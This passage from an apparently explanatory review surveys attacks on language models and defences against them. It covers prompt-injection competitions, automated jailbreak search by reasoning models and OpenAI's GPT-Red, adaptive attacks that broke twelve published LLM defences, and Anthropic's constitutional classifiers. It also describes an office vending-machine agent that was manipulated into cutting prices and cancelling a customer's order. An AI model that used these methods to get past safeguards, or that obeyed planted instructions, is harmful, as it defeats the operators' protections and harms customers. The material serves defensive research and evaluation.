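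The figures for Opus are also imprecise. With only 44 attacks, a measured rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from about 35% to 65%, and the uncertainty is greater if several of the attacks came from the same person or used the same idea. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the competition's activity.

Running each attack once adds more noise, because an attack that worked the first time often failed when repeated on the same model. Attacks on Opus worked about as often on several other models as they did on Opus itself, so switching to those models hardly reduced their success rate. Because repeats often fail, an attack that works on one bank may also fail on the first try at another that uses the same model from the same supplier.

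The success rates are a poor guide to how often such attacks will succeed in ordinary use. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A real attacker would usually have to guess or find out both. The organisers had asked for the developers' filters to be switched off, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering. Kimi K2 was the only one tested both ways, and 30% of the selected attacks succeeded against it with reasoning and 35% without. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could adapt to the agent's replies over several turns might do better.

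A few attacks were close to universal as well as transferable. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 successful attacks with nearly the same wording, all written by the same participant. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes for each case. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the number of successes rose sharply when participants discovered attacks of this kind.

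## Automation: machines that search for attacks

Finding an attack takes four steps. The attacker proposes an input, tries it on the target, judges whether it worked and, if it didn't, revises it. A machine can do any of these steps, and the methods attackers have used since the early 2000s differ mainly in how much of the work a person does.

| Method | Proposing | Trying | Judging | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
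| Script | A person supplies the ideas and the script combines them | Machine | Person or machine | A person, if anyone |
| Numerical optimiser | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, following a score |
| Language model in a fixed procedure | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, by a procedure that people designed |
| Reasoning model | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, by its own plan |

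A test like Wittel and Wu's, which used 1,000 padded versions of one spam message, needs only a script. They chose the word lists themselves and did not change the messages based on how the filters classified them. FAR.AI's random search for jailbreaks works in much the same way, but it uses published techniques instead of words, and a language model judges the results.

Numerical optimisers, such as the gradient searches of Biggio and colleagues and of Zou and colleagues, carry out all four steps without help. But they need a score to show whether each small change helped, which usually means white-box access to the target or to a surrogate. When they attack language models, they also tend to produce meaningless strings, which a filter for improbable text can easily detect.

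A language model can attack another with only black-box access, because it can read a refusal and write a new version of the request. In most such methods, people design the procedure, including how many versions to write and when to abandon one. The newest attackers are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering, and they can plan a whole conversation themselves.

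Newer methods have not replaced older ones. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classifies 30 jailbreak methods published between October 2023 and December 2025. Sixteen produce a single prompt and stop, and only six use the target's replies to revise their prompts.

### What feedback adds

The largest recent comparison of these methods comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026) reports automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from cybercrime to medical advice. A later revision added Claude Fable 5.1. The attackers were freely available language models, modified to not refuse to take part. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, rated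 the answer harmful.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In a tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones. In refinement, it keeps rewriting a single version.

| Attack | Uses the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Refinement (some subjects only) | Yes | 7.7 | 4.7 | not run |
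| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | No | 0.2 | under 0.1 | not run |

The rates for fixed disguises are per attempt, with six disguises for each request, while the other rates are per request. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 had come on different requests, the disguises would have worked on only 1% of requests.

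Feedback therefore made a large difference for the two older models, but not for Fable 5.1, where one persuasive rewording did nearly as well as a full search. On requests about fraud and other crime, a single rewording worked 15.7% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.5% against Fable 5. A newer version of a model can evidently be easier to attack, though the size of the change is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. Whether Fable 5.1 ranks below Opus 4.8 also depends on how many of the five judges' votes are required. If two had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have been slightly weaker. Fable 5 was the most robust under every voting rule.

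Franco concludes that Fable 5's apparent robustness to tree search comes largely from refusing more often. It answered 56% of the attacking prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the prompts that each model answered, tree search succeeded at similar rates, with 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. A safeguard is meant to block harmful requests, so refusing more often is a weakness only if the model also refuses harmless ones.

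Franco's attacks produced 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because FAR.AI sought one attack that would work on most requests in a domain, while Franco's software could search for a new one for each request. FAR.AI also left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target, and many of Franco's requests concerned milder subjects than FAR.AI's. In cybersecurity, which both tests covered, tree search succeeded on only 0.6% of requests to Fable 5.

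### Learning from failed attempts

Feedback helps an attacker only if the attacker can remember earlier attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Adversaries* with a benchmark presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It has 21 scenarios in which one model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and remembers all of them, but the target starts each round afresh, as a chatbot does when someone opens a new conversation.

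Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests. In the first round, attackers succeeded in 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising.

These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 independent tries, which is not far below the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues had also revised their scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, which probably helped keep the first-round rates low. Franco found, by contrast, that about half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded at the first step.

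Jain and colleagues found better evidence of learning in a control experiment on three of the scenarios. They compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target's replies with one that could not. Both had 15 attempts. The attacker with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none.

Memory helps the target as well. In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 57% of contests when the target kept no memory of earlier attempts and 31% when it did. The rate fell to 15% when the attackers' instructions were written for a target with a memory, perhaps because those instructions suited the attackers less well. An attacker who can keep opening new conversations avoids this disadvantage unless the operator tracks attempts across conversations.

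Together, the three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though in three times as many contests. A tester who relies on one attacking model will therefore miss weaknesses that another would find.

An attacker can also get feedback from a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes an automated search that developed attacks only on a freely available model, then tried them on five commercial models with 40 harmful requests. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 5, answers scored at least 4 for 90% of requests to GPT-4o mini, 70% each for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 17.5% and 15% for two Claude models. Between 5% and 27.5% of requests got an answer with the top score, depending on the model, so the success rates depend heavily on how harmful an answer has to be to count as a success.

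These rates are much higher than the competition on indirect injections would suggest, since attacks developed there on a weak model rarely worked on strong ones. Jain and colleagues' results are closer to the competition's. When they replayed successful sequences of inputs, 67% worked again on the same model and 12% worked on a different one. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

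### Reasoning models that plan their own attacks

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, removed most of the procedure around the attacking model. They gave each of four reasoning models a harmful request and general advice on how to pursue it, then left the model to hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. They did this for 70 requests, which produced 25,200 replies from the targets. Three other models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions a layperson could follow.

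The overall success rate was 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received the highest score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the success rate for individual conversations or for any one target. The share of replies with the highest score was far lower, from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for those about cybercrime, but many of the other replies came early in a conversation, before the attacker had asked for anything harmful.

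The results for individual models are more informative. For each target, the table gives the percentage of requests that received the highest score from at least one attacker. For each attacker, it gives the percentage of requests on which that attacker succeeded against at least one target.

| Target | Requests (%) | Attacker | Requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86 | Qwen3 235B | 12.86 |
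| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43 |
| o4-mini | 34.29 | Grok 3 Mini | 87.14 |
| GPT-4o | 61.43 | DeepSeek-R1 | 90.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00 | | |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave the most harmful kind of answer to 2 requests, and DeepSeek-V3 gave it to 63. An operator choosing between these models would learn almost nothing from the overall figure.

The attackers differed nearly as much. Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

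In one of two control experiments, Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests directly to the targets. The average score was below 0.5, and DeepSeek-V3, which gave the most answers with the highest score, gave them for only about 4% of requests. The attackers' conversations therefore made a large difference, though the comparison somewhat overstates it, because each target had 40 chances to give a harmful answer to each request in the main experiment and apparently only one in the control.

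The other control kept the conversations and the attacker's instructions but used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker. Only four of 900 replies received the highest score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the attack requires advanced reasoning. They may be right, but they tested only one model without it. Reasoning is not sufficient, because Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, produced a lower average score (0.55) than DeepSeek-V3 (0.885).

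The judges' scores closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 100 replies. But Hagendorff and colleagues could not check whether most of the harmful answers were accurate, and they accept that judging whether someone could carry out a given set of instructions is subjective.

### The gap in ability between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) examined whether more capable models are better at attacking. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets. They removed the attackers' refusal training so that none would decline the task. For each pair, they used up to four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with as many as 25 attempts at each, and recorded the best method's success rate per request.

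The measure of general ability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. More capable targets were harder to attack, and success fell quickly once the target's ability exceeded the attacker's.

Panfilov and colleagues expressed the gap between an attacker's score $a$ and a target's score $t$ as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

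The gap is zero when the scores are equal and positive when the attacker is more capable. If $s$ is the success rate, the median relationship across targets was

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

Suppose a target scores 60% on the test. The formula gives a success rate of 10% for an attacker that scores 40%, 31% for one that also scores 60%, and 71% for one that scores 80%. So a deployed model can become less secure without changing, because outsiders have obtained a better model to attack it with.

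General ability is a rougher guide to robustness than the formula suggests, and a developer's safety training can matter more. Four early Llama models, which the median excludes, were much more robust than their scores implied, possibly because their developer had trained them to refuse very readily. Later Llama models lost most of this advantage.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's success correlated more closely with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering. Persuasiveness might explain this, although a multiple-choice test does not measure it directly.

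Another test varied the model that judged the attempts while keeping the attacker fixed. Better judges picked out the most promising prompt more often, but after 25 attempts the success rate was nearly the same whichever model judged. Proposing good attacks therefore seems to matter more than recognising them, at least when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

They used the formula to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve, treating a person as an attacker who scores 89.8%. This forecast is the most speculative part of the work, because people can carry a trick from one problem to the next, which the tested methods don't do, and a test score is a poor measure of an experienced attacker's skill. People still succeeded in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, though rarely against the hardest model.

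### Rebuilding published attacks

Jailbreak Foundry automates the different task of turning published descriptions of attacks into working software. Engineers who maintain test suites have usually done this by hand, so new attacks reach the suites weeks or months late. In Fang and colleagues' system, one language model reads the paper and writes a plan, another writes the program, and a third checks the program against the plan and sends it back if something is wrong. The system took an average of 28.2 minutes to rebuild an attack.

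The researchers then ran each of the 30 rebuilt attacks under conditions as close as possible to those in the original paper. The success rates typically differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points, with individual attacks ranging from 16 points below to 20 above. On average, they were only 0.26 points higher than published, because the overshoots and undershoots largely cancelled out.

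For 22 of the attacks, the system could also read the original researchers' code. To see how much this helped, Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without it. The average success rate was 86% with the code and 66.5% without, compared with 77% in the original papers. A written description is often enough to produce a working attack, though usually a weaker one, so withholding code gives only a little protection.

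The rebuilt attacks also allow a rare comparison of many methods on the same models. Methods that revise their prompts using the target's replies had the highest average success rate across ten target models, at 60%. But on GPT-5.1 they succeeded only 27% of the time, compared with 51% for methods that try several variants and keep the best. The average success rate on GPT-5.1 across all 30 attacks was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%, so a developer who tested it with only a few could easily have misjudged how vulnerable the model was.

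Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could help attackers as well as testers. The danger depends partly on how quickly developers respond to publication. FAR.AI expected exact copies of well-known jailbreaks to work poorly because developers block them, so it adapted the underlying ideas instead. Jailbreak Foundry aims to reproduce an attack faithfully, so it mainly helps attackers act quickly, before developers have responded.

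### How developers attack their own models

Developers use the same kinds of automation before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to search for attacks. During training, GPT-Red attacked a varied group of other models. It earned a reward when it made one of them fail, for instance by getting it to obey a planted instruction. The other models earned rewards for resisting the attacks and completing their original tasks. As these models improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

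OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the scenarios from the indirect injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, and human testers found one in 13%. These rates are per scenario rather than per attempt, so they favour whoever makes more attempts, and a machine can make very many.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It found attacks in a simulation first, then used them on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The agent had the authority to take all these actions, so the attacks did not depend on a flaw in the ordinary software.

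OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Training on these attacks should produce some improvement against them, and the figure does not show how the model would perform against an attacker using different methods. An early version of GPT-Red had found that text imitating a model's own reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Such attacks work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a large improvement but still a much higher rate than 0.05%.

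OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single A100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The company planned to continue automated attacks while the model was in service.

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra later in 2026, OpenAI ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest internal attackers and checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers that can block a request the model would have answered.

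Automation makes attacks easy to repeat, and Anthropic publishes results for repeated attempts. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, success rates varied greatly by setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

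If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Some goals must therefore have been much harder than others. About a fifth were not achieved in any of the 200 attempts, so extra attempts cannot make up for every weakness in an automated attacker.

In coding tasks, Claude Fable 5 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.8. Attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the Fable 5 system card. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

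### How much skill an attacker still needs

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning models have turned jailbreaking into "an inexpensive activity accessible to non-experts". Franco's results partly support this, because the attacking models got more than 3,000 harmful answers from the three Claude models without a human expert guiding them.

But experts had prepared the attackers in both cases. Franco's software follows methods that other researchers invented. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote their attackers' instructions after extensive testing, and simply telling the models to jailbreak the target did not appear to work. The attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion that the instructions suggested and showed little creativity. A non-expert with only the reasoning model would have lacked these instructions, which were an important part of the attack.

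FAR.AI's test is the most direct evidence that skill still helps. Its expert found far more universal jailbreaks than random search did, from half as many combinations. However, both searches used the same pool of techniques, and Timm and colleagues found that the pairs of model and subject that were easiest for the expert were nearly always the easiest for the random search too. The expert mainly avoided techniques that contributed little or made an attack worse.

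Random search is also a crude form of automation, because it never revises an attack. The comparison therefore shows only that an expert using the software beats a machine that guesses. An expert might not beat a machine that learns from its failures. In OpenAI's test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, which suggests that a machine trained to attack may have a large advantage. Building GPT-Red took specialists and an enormous amount of computing power, and OpenAI keeps it separate from the models it releases.

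Automation has thus moved much of the skill an attack requires from the person who carries it out to the people who build the tools. An unskilled attacker's abilities depend on which tools are available. Hagendorff and colleagues shared their instructions only with researchers who had a reasonable need for them, but several of the other teams published their code.

Some of the remaining work requires knowledge of the subject rather than of jailbreaks. A person gains less from instructions if they can't tell whether the instructions would work, and testers have the same difficulty judging how dangerous an answer is. The AI company Faculty built an automated tester for biological threats with this in mind. According to Faculty's *Beyond manual red teaming*, the system generates and scores many conversations, then selects the ones a human expert should read.

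## Defences and attackers who adapt to them

Developers often test a new defence on other people's published attacks. Passing shows that the defence works against those attacks, but an attacker can then study it and look for something it misses. An adaptive attack is one designed or revised to defeat a particular defence.

Published attacks are also an unusually easy test of a defence. Their inventors designed them to beat other systems, and the defence's developer has often used the same or similar attacks to build it. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues modified in 2004 had a similar advantage, because the spammers in their model did not know it had changed.

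### Image defences that failed

Some researchers proposed separate detectors to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers and broke all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know which defence was in use. Adversarial images did not need to have the properties that the detectors looked for.

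*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had argued that all nine withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. An attacker normally uses the gradient to decide how to alter an image, but a defence can make the gradient useless, for instance by changing each image at random before classifying it. The usual search then fails, although the adversarial examples still exist. Biggio and colleagues had encountered an accidental version of this problem in 2013, when their search stalled on neural networks.

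Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, using attacks that accounted for the obfuscation. They kept their changes to the images within the limits that each defence's developers had set. Six of the models classified between 0% and 9% of the altered images correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test of a defence has gone wrong. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, since they could replace it with a different picture. If a test's results break either rule, the attack is probably faulty, and the defence's good score is little evidence that it works.

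By 2020, researchers expected developers to test any new defence against adaptive attacks, and most developers tried to do so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless got past 13 defences whose developers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be tailored to the defence.

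A few defences have a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, for example, a model classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. This answer provably cannot change if the attacker's alteration is small enough. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the guaranteed limit is typically so small that an attacker can exceed it with changes people still can't see, and the method takes a lot of computation.

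### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers working on language models mostly went back to testing defences on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider these defences less well tested than image defences were a decade earlier. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each of 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with the methods they thought most likely to work. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

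| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |
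| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The team didn't test all the defences the same way, so the table doesn't rank them. It does show how misleading the results of the old attacks were. On a standard set of injections, the attack success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The hidden checks depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time on a different task and compares the actions from the two runs. If the agent tries to do the same thing both times, the instruction to do it probably came from the material it was reading. An attacker who knew how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 76% for one who didn't, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

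Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selection of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. Hundreds of people have an advantage over one program, and the comparison may already be out of date because OpenAI's GPT-Red has since outperformed human testers. The results also qualify Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion about automation. A general search program can now break many defences with little tailoring, but it still missed weaknesses that people found.

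These conditions favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, and their automated search received the filters' confidence scores, which a real operator could withhold. They tested whether each defence could be beaten at all, and did not measure how much work that would take. They still recommend filters as a limited part of a wider defence, because filters stop some careless or unsophisticated attackers. A developer deciding whether a defence is worth having therefore also needs to know how much work it adds for the attackers it doesn't stop.

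### Training on attacks

Two of the nine image defences from 2018 did not obscure the gradient. Both used adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the more successful version, the developer looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right],$$

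where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the attacker's change, with no pixel changing by more than $\varepsilon$, and $\ell$ a measure of the model's error. The inner part finds the change that does the most damage to the model as it currently stands. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that damage, averaged over the training images. Each adjustment alters which changes are most damaging, so the developer has to keep computing new attacks throughout training.

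Athalye and colleagues found that this model still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. The images were small photographs in ten classes, and an ordinary network classified 95% of them correctly when they were unaltered. An accuracy of 47% would be unacceptable in most applications, but it was an improvement that held under adaptive attack. The other version, which relied partly on attacks computed in advance against an earlier model, scored 15%, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only about half as much.

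Adversarial training has other drawbacks. It protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, becomes harder to apply as models grow, and usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

According to Nasr and colleagues, the three language-model defences in the table that used training failed for much the same reason as the weaker image defence. The defences' developers had trained the models on fixed or weak attacks, and the models did not learn to resist new ones. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red comes closer to the successful image method, because the attacker kept adapting as the target models improved.

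### Constitutional classifiers

A developer can put filters around a model instead of relying on it to refuse harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's message. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Both classifiers are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. On chemical weapons, for instance, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

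The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues reason that making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of 20 independent steps, the chance of getting all 20 answers is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%. This reasoning does not apply when a single answer is enough to do harm.

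To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants knew how the system was built, and had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. About 183 people actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the scoring system, for example with very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details.

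This was a much better test than a list of old jailbreaks, but the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot service, which is too much for any company to sell. The thousands of hours of testing therefore showed that filters can be very hard to get past if the developer lets them block any number of harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computing. Some of the jailbreaks were designed to evade classifiers, but the set was fixed, so the test did not include attackers adapting to this system's responses.

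In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to get past its classifiers, in a trial that covered chemical weapons only. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did over the next two days, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Their task was easier than a criminal's because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. A criminal who couldn't judge the chemistry would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked.

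### Later versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic found and fixed a weakness in this design. The output classifier was given the answer without the question, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question. The new "exchange classifier" processes both together. It needs more compute, so a check that needs little compute runs first and passes on only the exchanges it flags as suspicious. In the final version, this first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already produced while generating its answer.

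The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
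| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four. If the final version were no better, the testers would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the underlying model between some of the tests.

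Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The new architecture can account for little of that drop, because the older design in the table, which Cunningham and colleagues had rebuilt and adjusted, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in more than 1,700 hours. The testers also found none for the two-stage version that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme can therefore miss weaknesses that more determined attackers would find.

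Some jailbreaks also lower the quality of the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that disguised both the request and the reply. On difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### Why layers help

If an attack has to pass several independent checks, its chance of success is the product of its chances at each one. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. Sharma and colleagues found that a sample of attempts from their first test succeeded 14% of the time against the model's own refusals, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

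Real filters are not fully independent, since an attack that fools one may well fool another trained on the same data. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, stacking detectors did not solve the problem. The probe in Anthropic's later system was useful partly because it worked differently. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, its scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. The probe and the separate classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

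### The arithmetic of false alarms

A filter with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million messages, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. The numbers of true and false alerts are

$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.001 \times 9{,}999{,}900 \approx 10{,}000.$$

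Fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine. Catching every attack would add only five genuine alerts. The operator would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one message in 100,000 for half the alerts to be genuine.

How much this matters depends on what the operator does with an alert. If the system refuses to answer, 10,000 unnecessary refusals in 10 million messages may be tolerable. The 44% refusal rate of Anthropic's prototype would have meant 4.4 million refusals. If an investigator spends five minutes on each alert, finding the 95 attacks takes more than 800 hours.

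A second check reduces the load. The probe in Anthropic's final version passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more computing power, and the system refused only 0.05% of all traffic. In the example above, the classifier would check about 550,000 messages and the system would refuse about 5,000. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one uses a little computing time rather than causing a refusal or taking up an investigator's time.

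Operators can also look for accounts that set off the filter repeatedly. If the filter detects 95% of an attacker's messages and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten messages has a 40% chance of getting at least one past it. But the attacker would also set off nine or ten alerts on average, while an honest user who sent ten messages would have about a 1% chance of setting off any. Monitoring whole accounts should therefore work much better than judging each message separately.

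This advantage shrinks if attackers spread their attempts over many accounts. False alarms also fall unevenly on honest users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than other questions, so a chemistry student might look as suspicious as an attacker. The 95% in the example is too high if the developer measured it on old attacks, because people who have learned what the filter misses will set off fewer alerts.

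### Repairing weaknesses quickly

Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the 2025 public trial, so participants could study a fixed target. In normal use, Anthropic could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. The training examples are generated from a written set of rules, called a constitution, so developers can add a new kind of attack to the constitution and generate examples of it.

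Repairing jailbreaks quickly makes them less useful to attackers, though no harder to find. Spending 30 hours to find a jailbreak is more worthwhile if it works for a year than if it works for a day. Quick repairs also discourage attackers from sharing jailbreaks, because the developer is more likely to notice one that spreads widely.

Like any defence built on old attacks, a repair can fail against new variants. After OpenAI's update in November 2023 weakened the best jailbreaks, light rewording restored much of their strength. The developer also has to notice the attack, which is hard if the attacker uses it rarely and nearly all alerts are false. Developers cannot force a repair on people who have already downloaded a freely available model, because those people can keep using the old version or remove its safeguards altogether.

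### Limiting what an agent may do

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked try to stop a model from being fooled or to detect when it has been. An operator can instead assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and limit the damage they can do when they succeed. David C of the NCSC recommends this approach for prompt injection.

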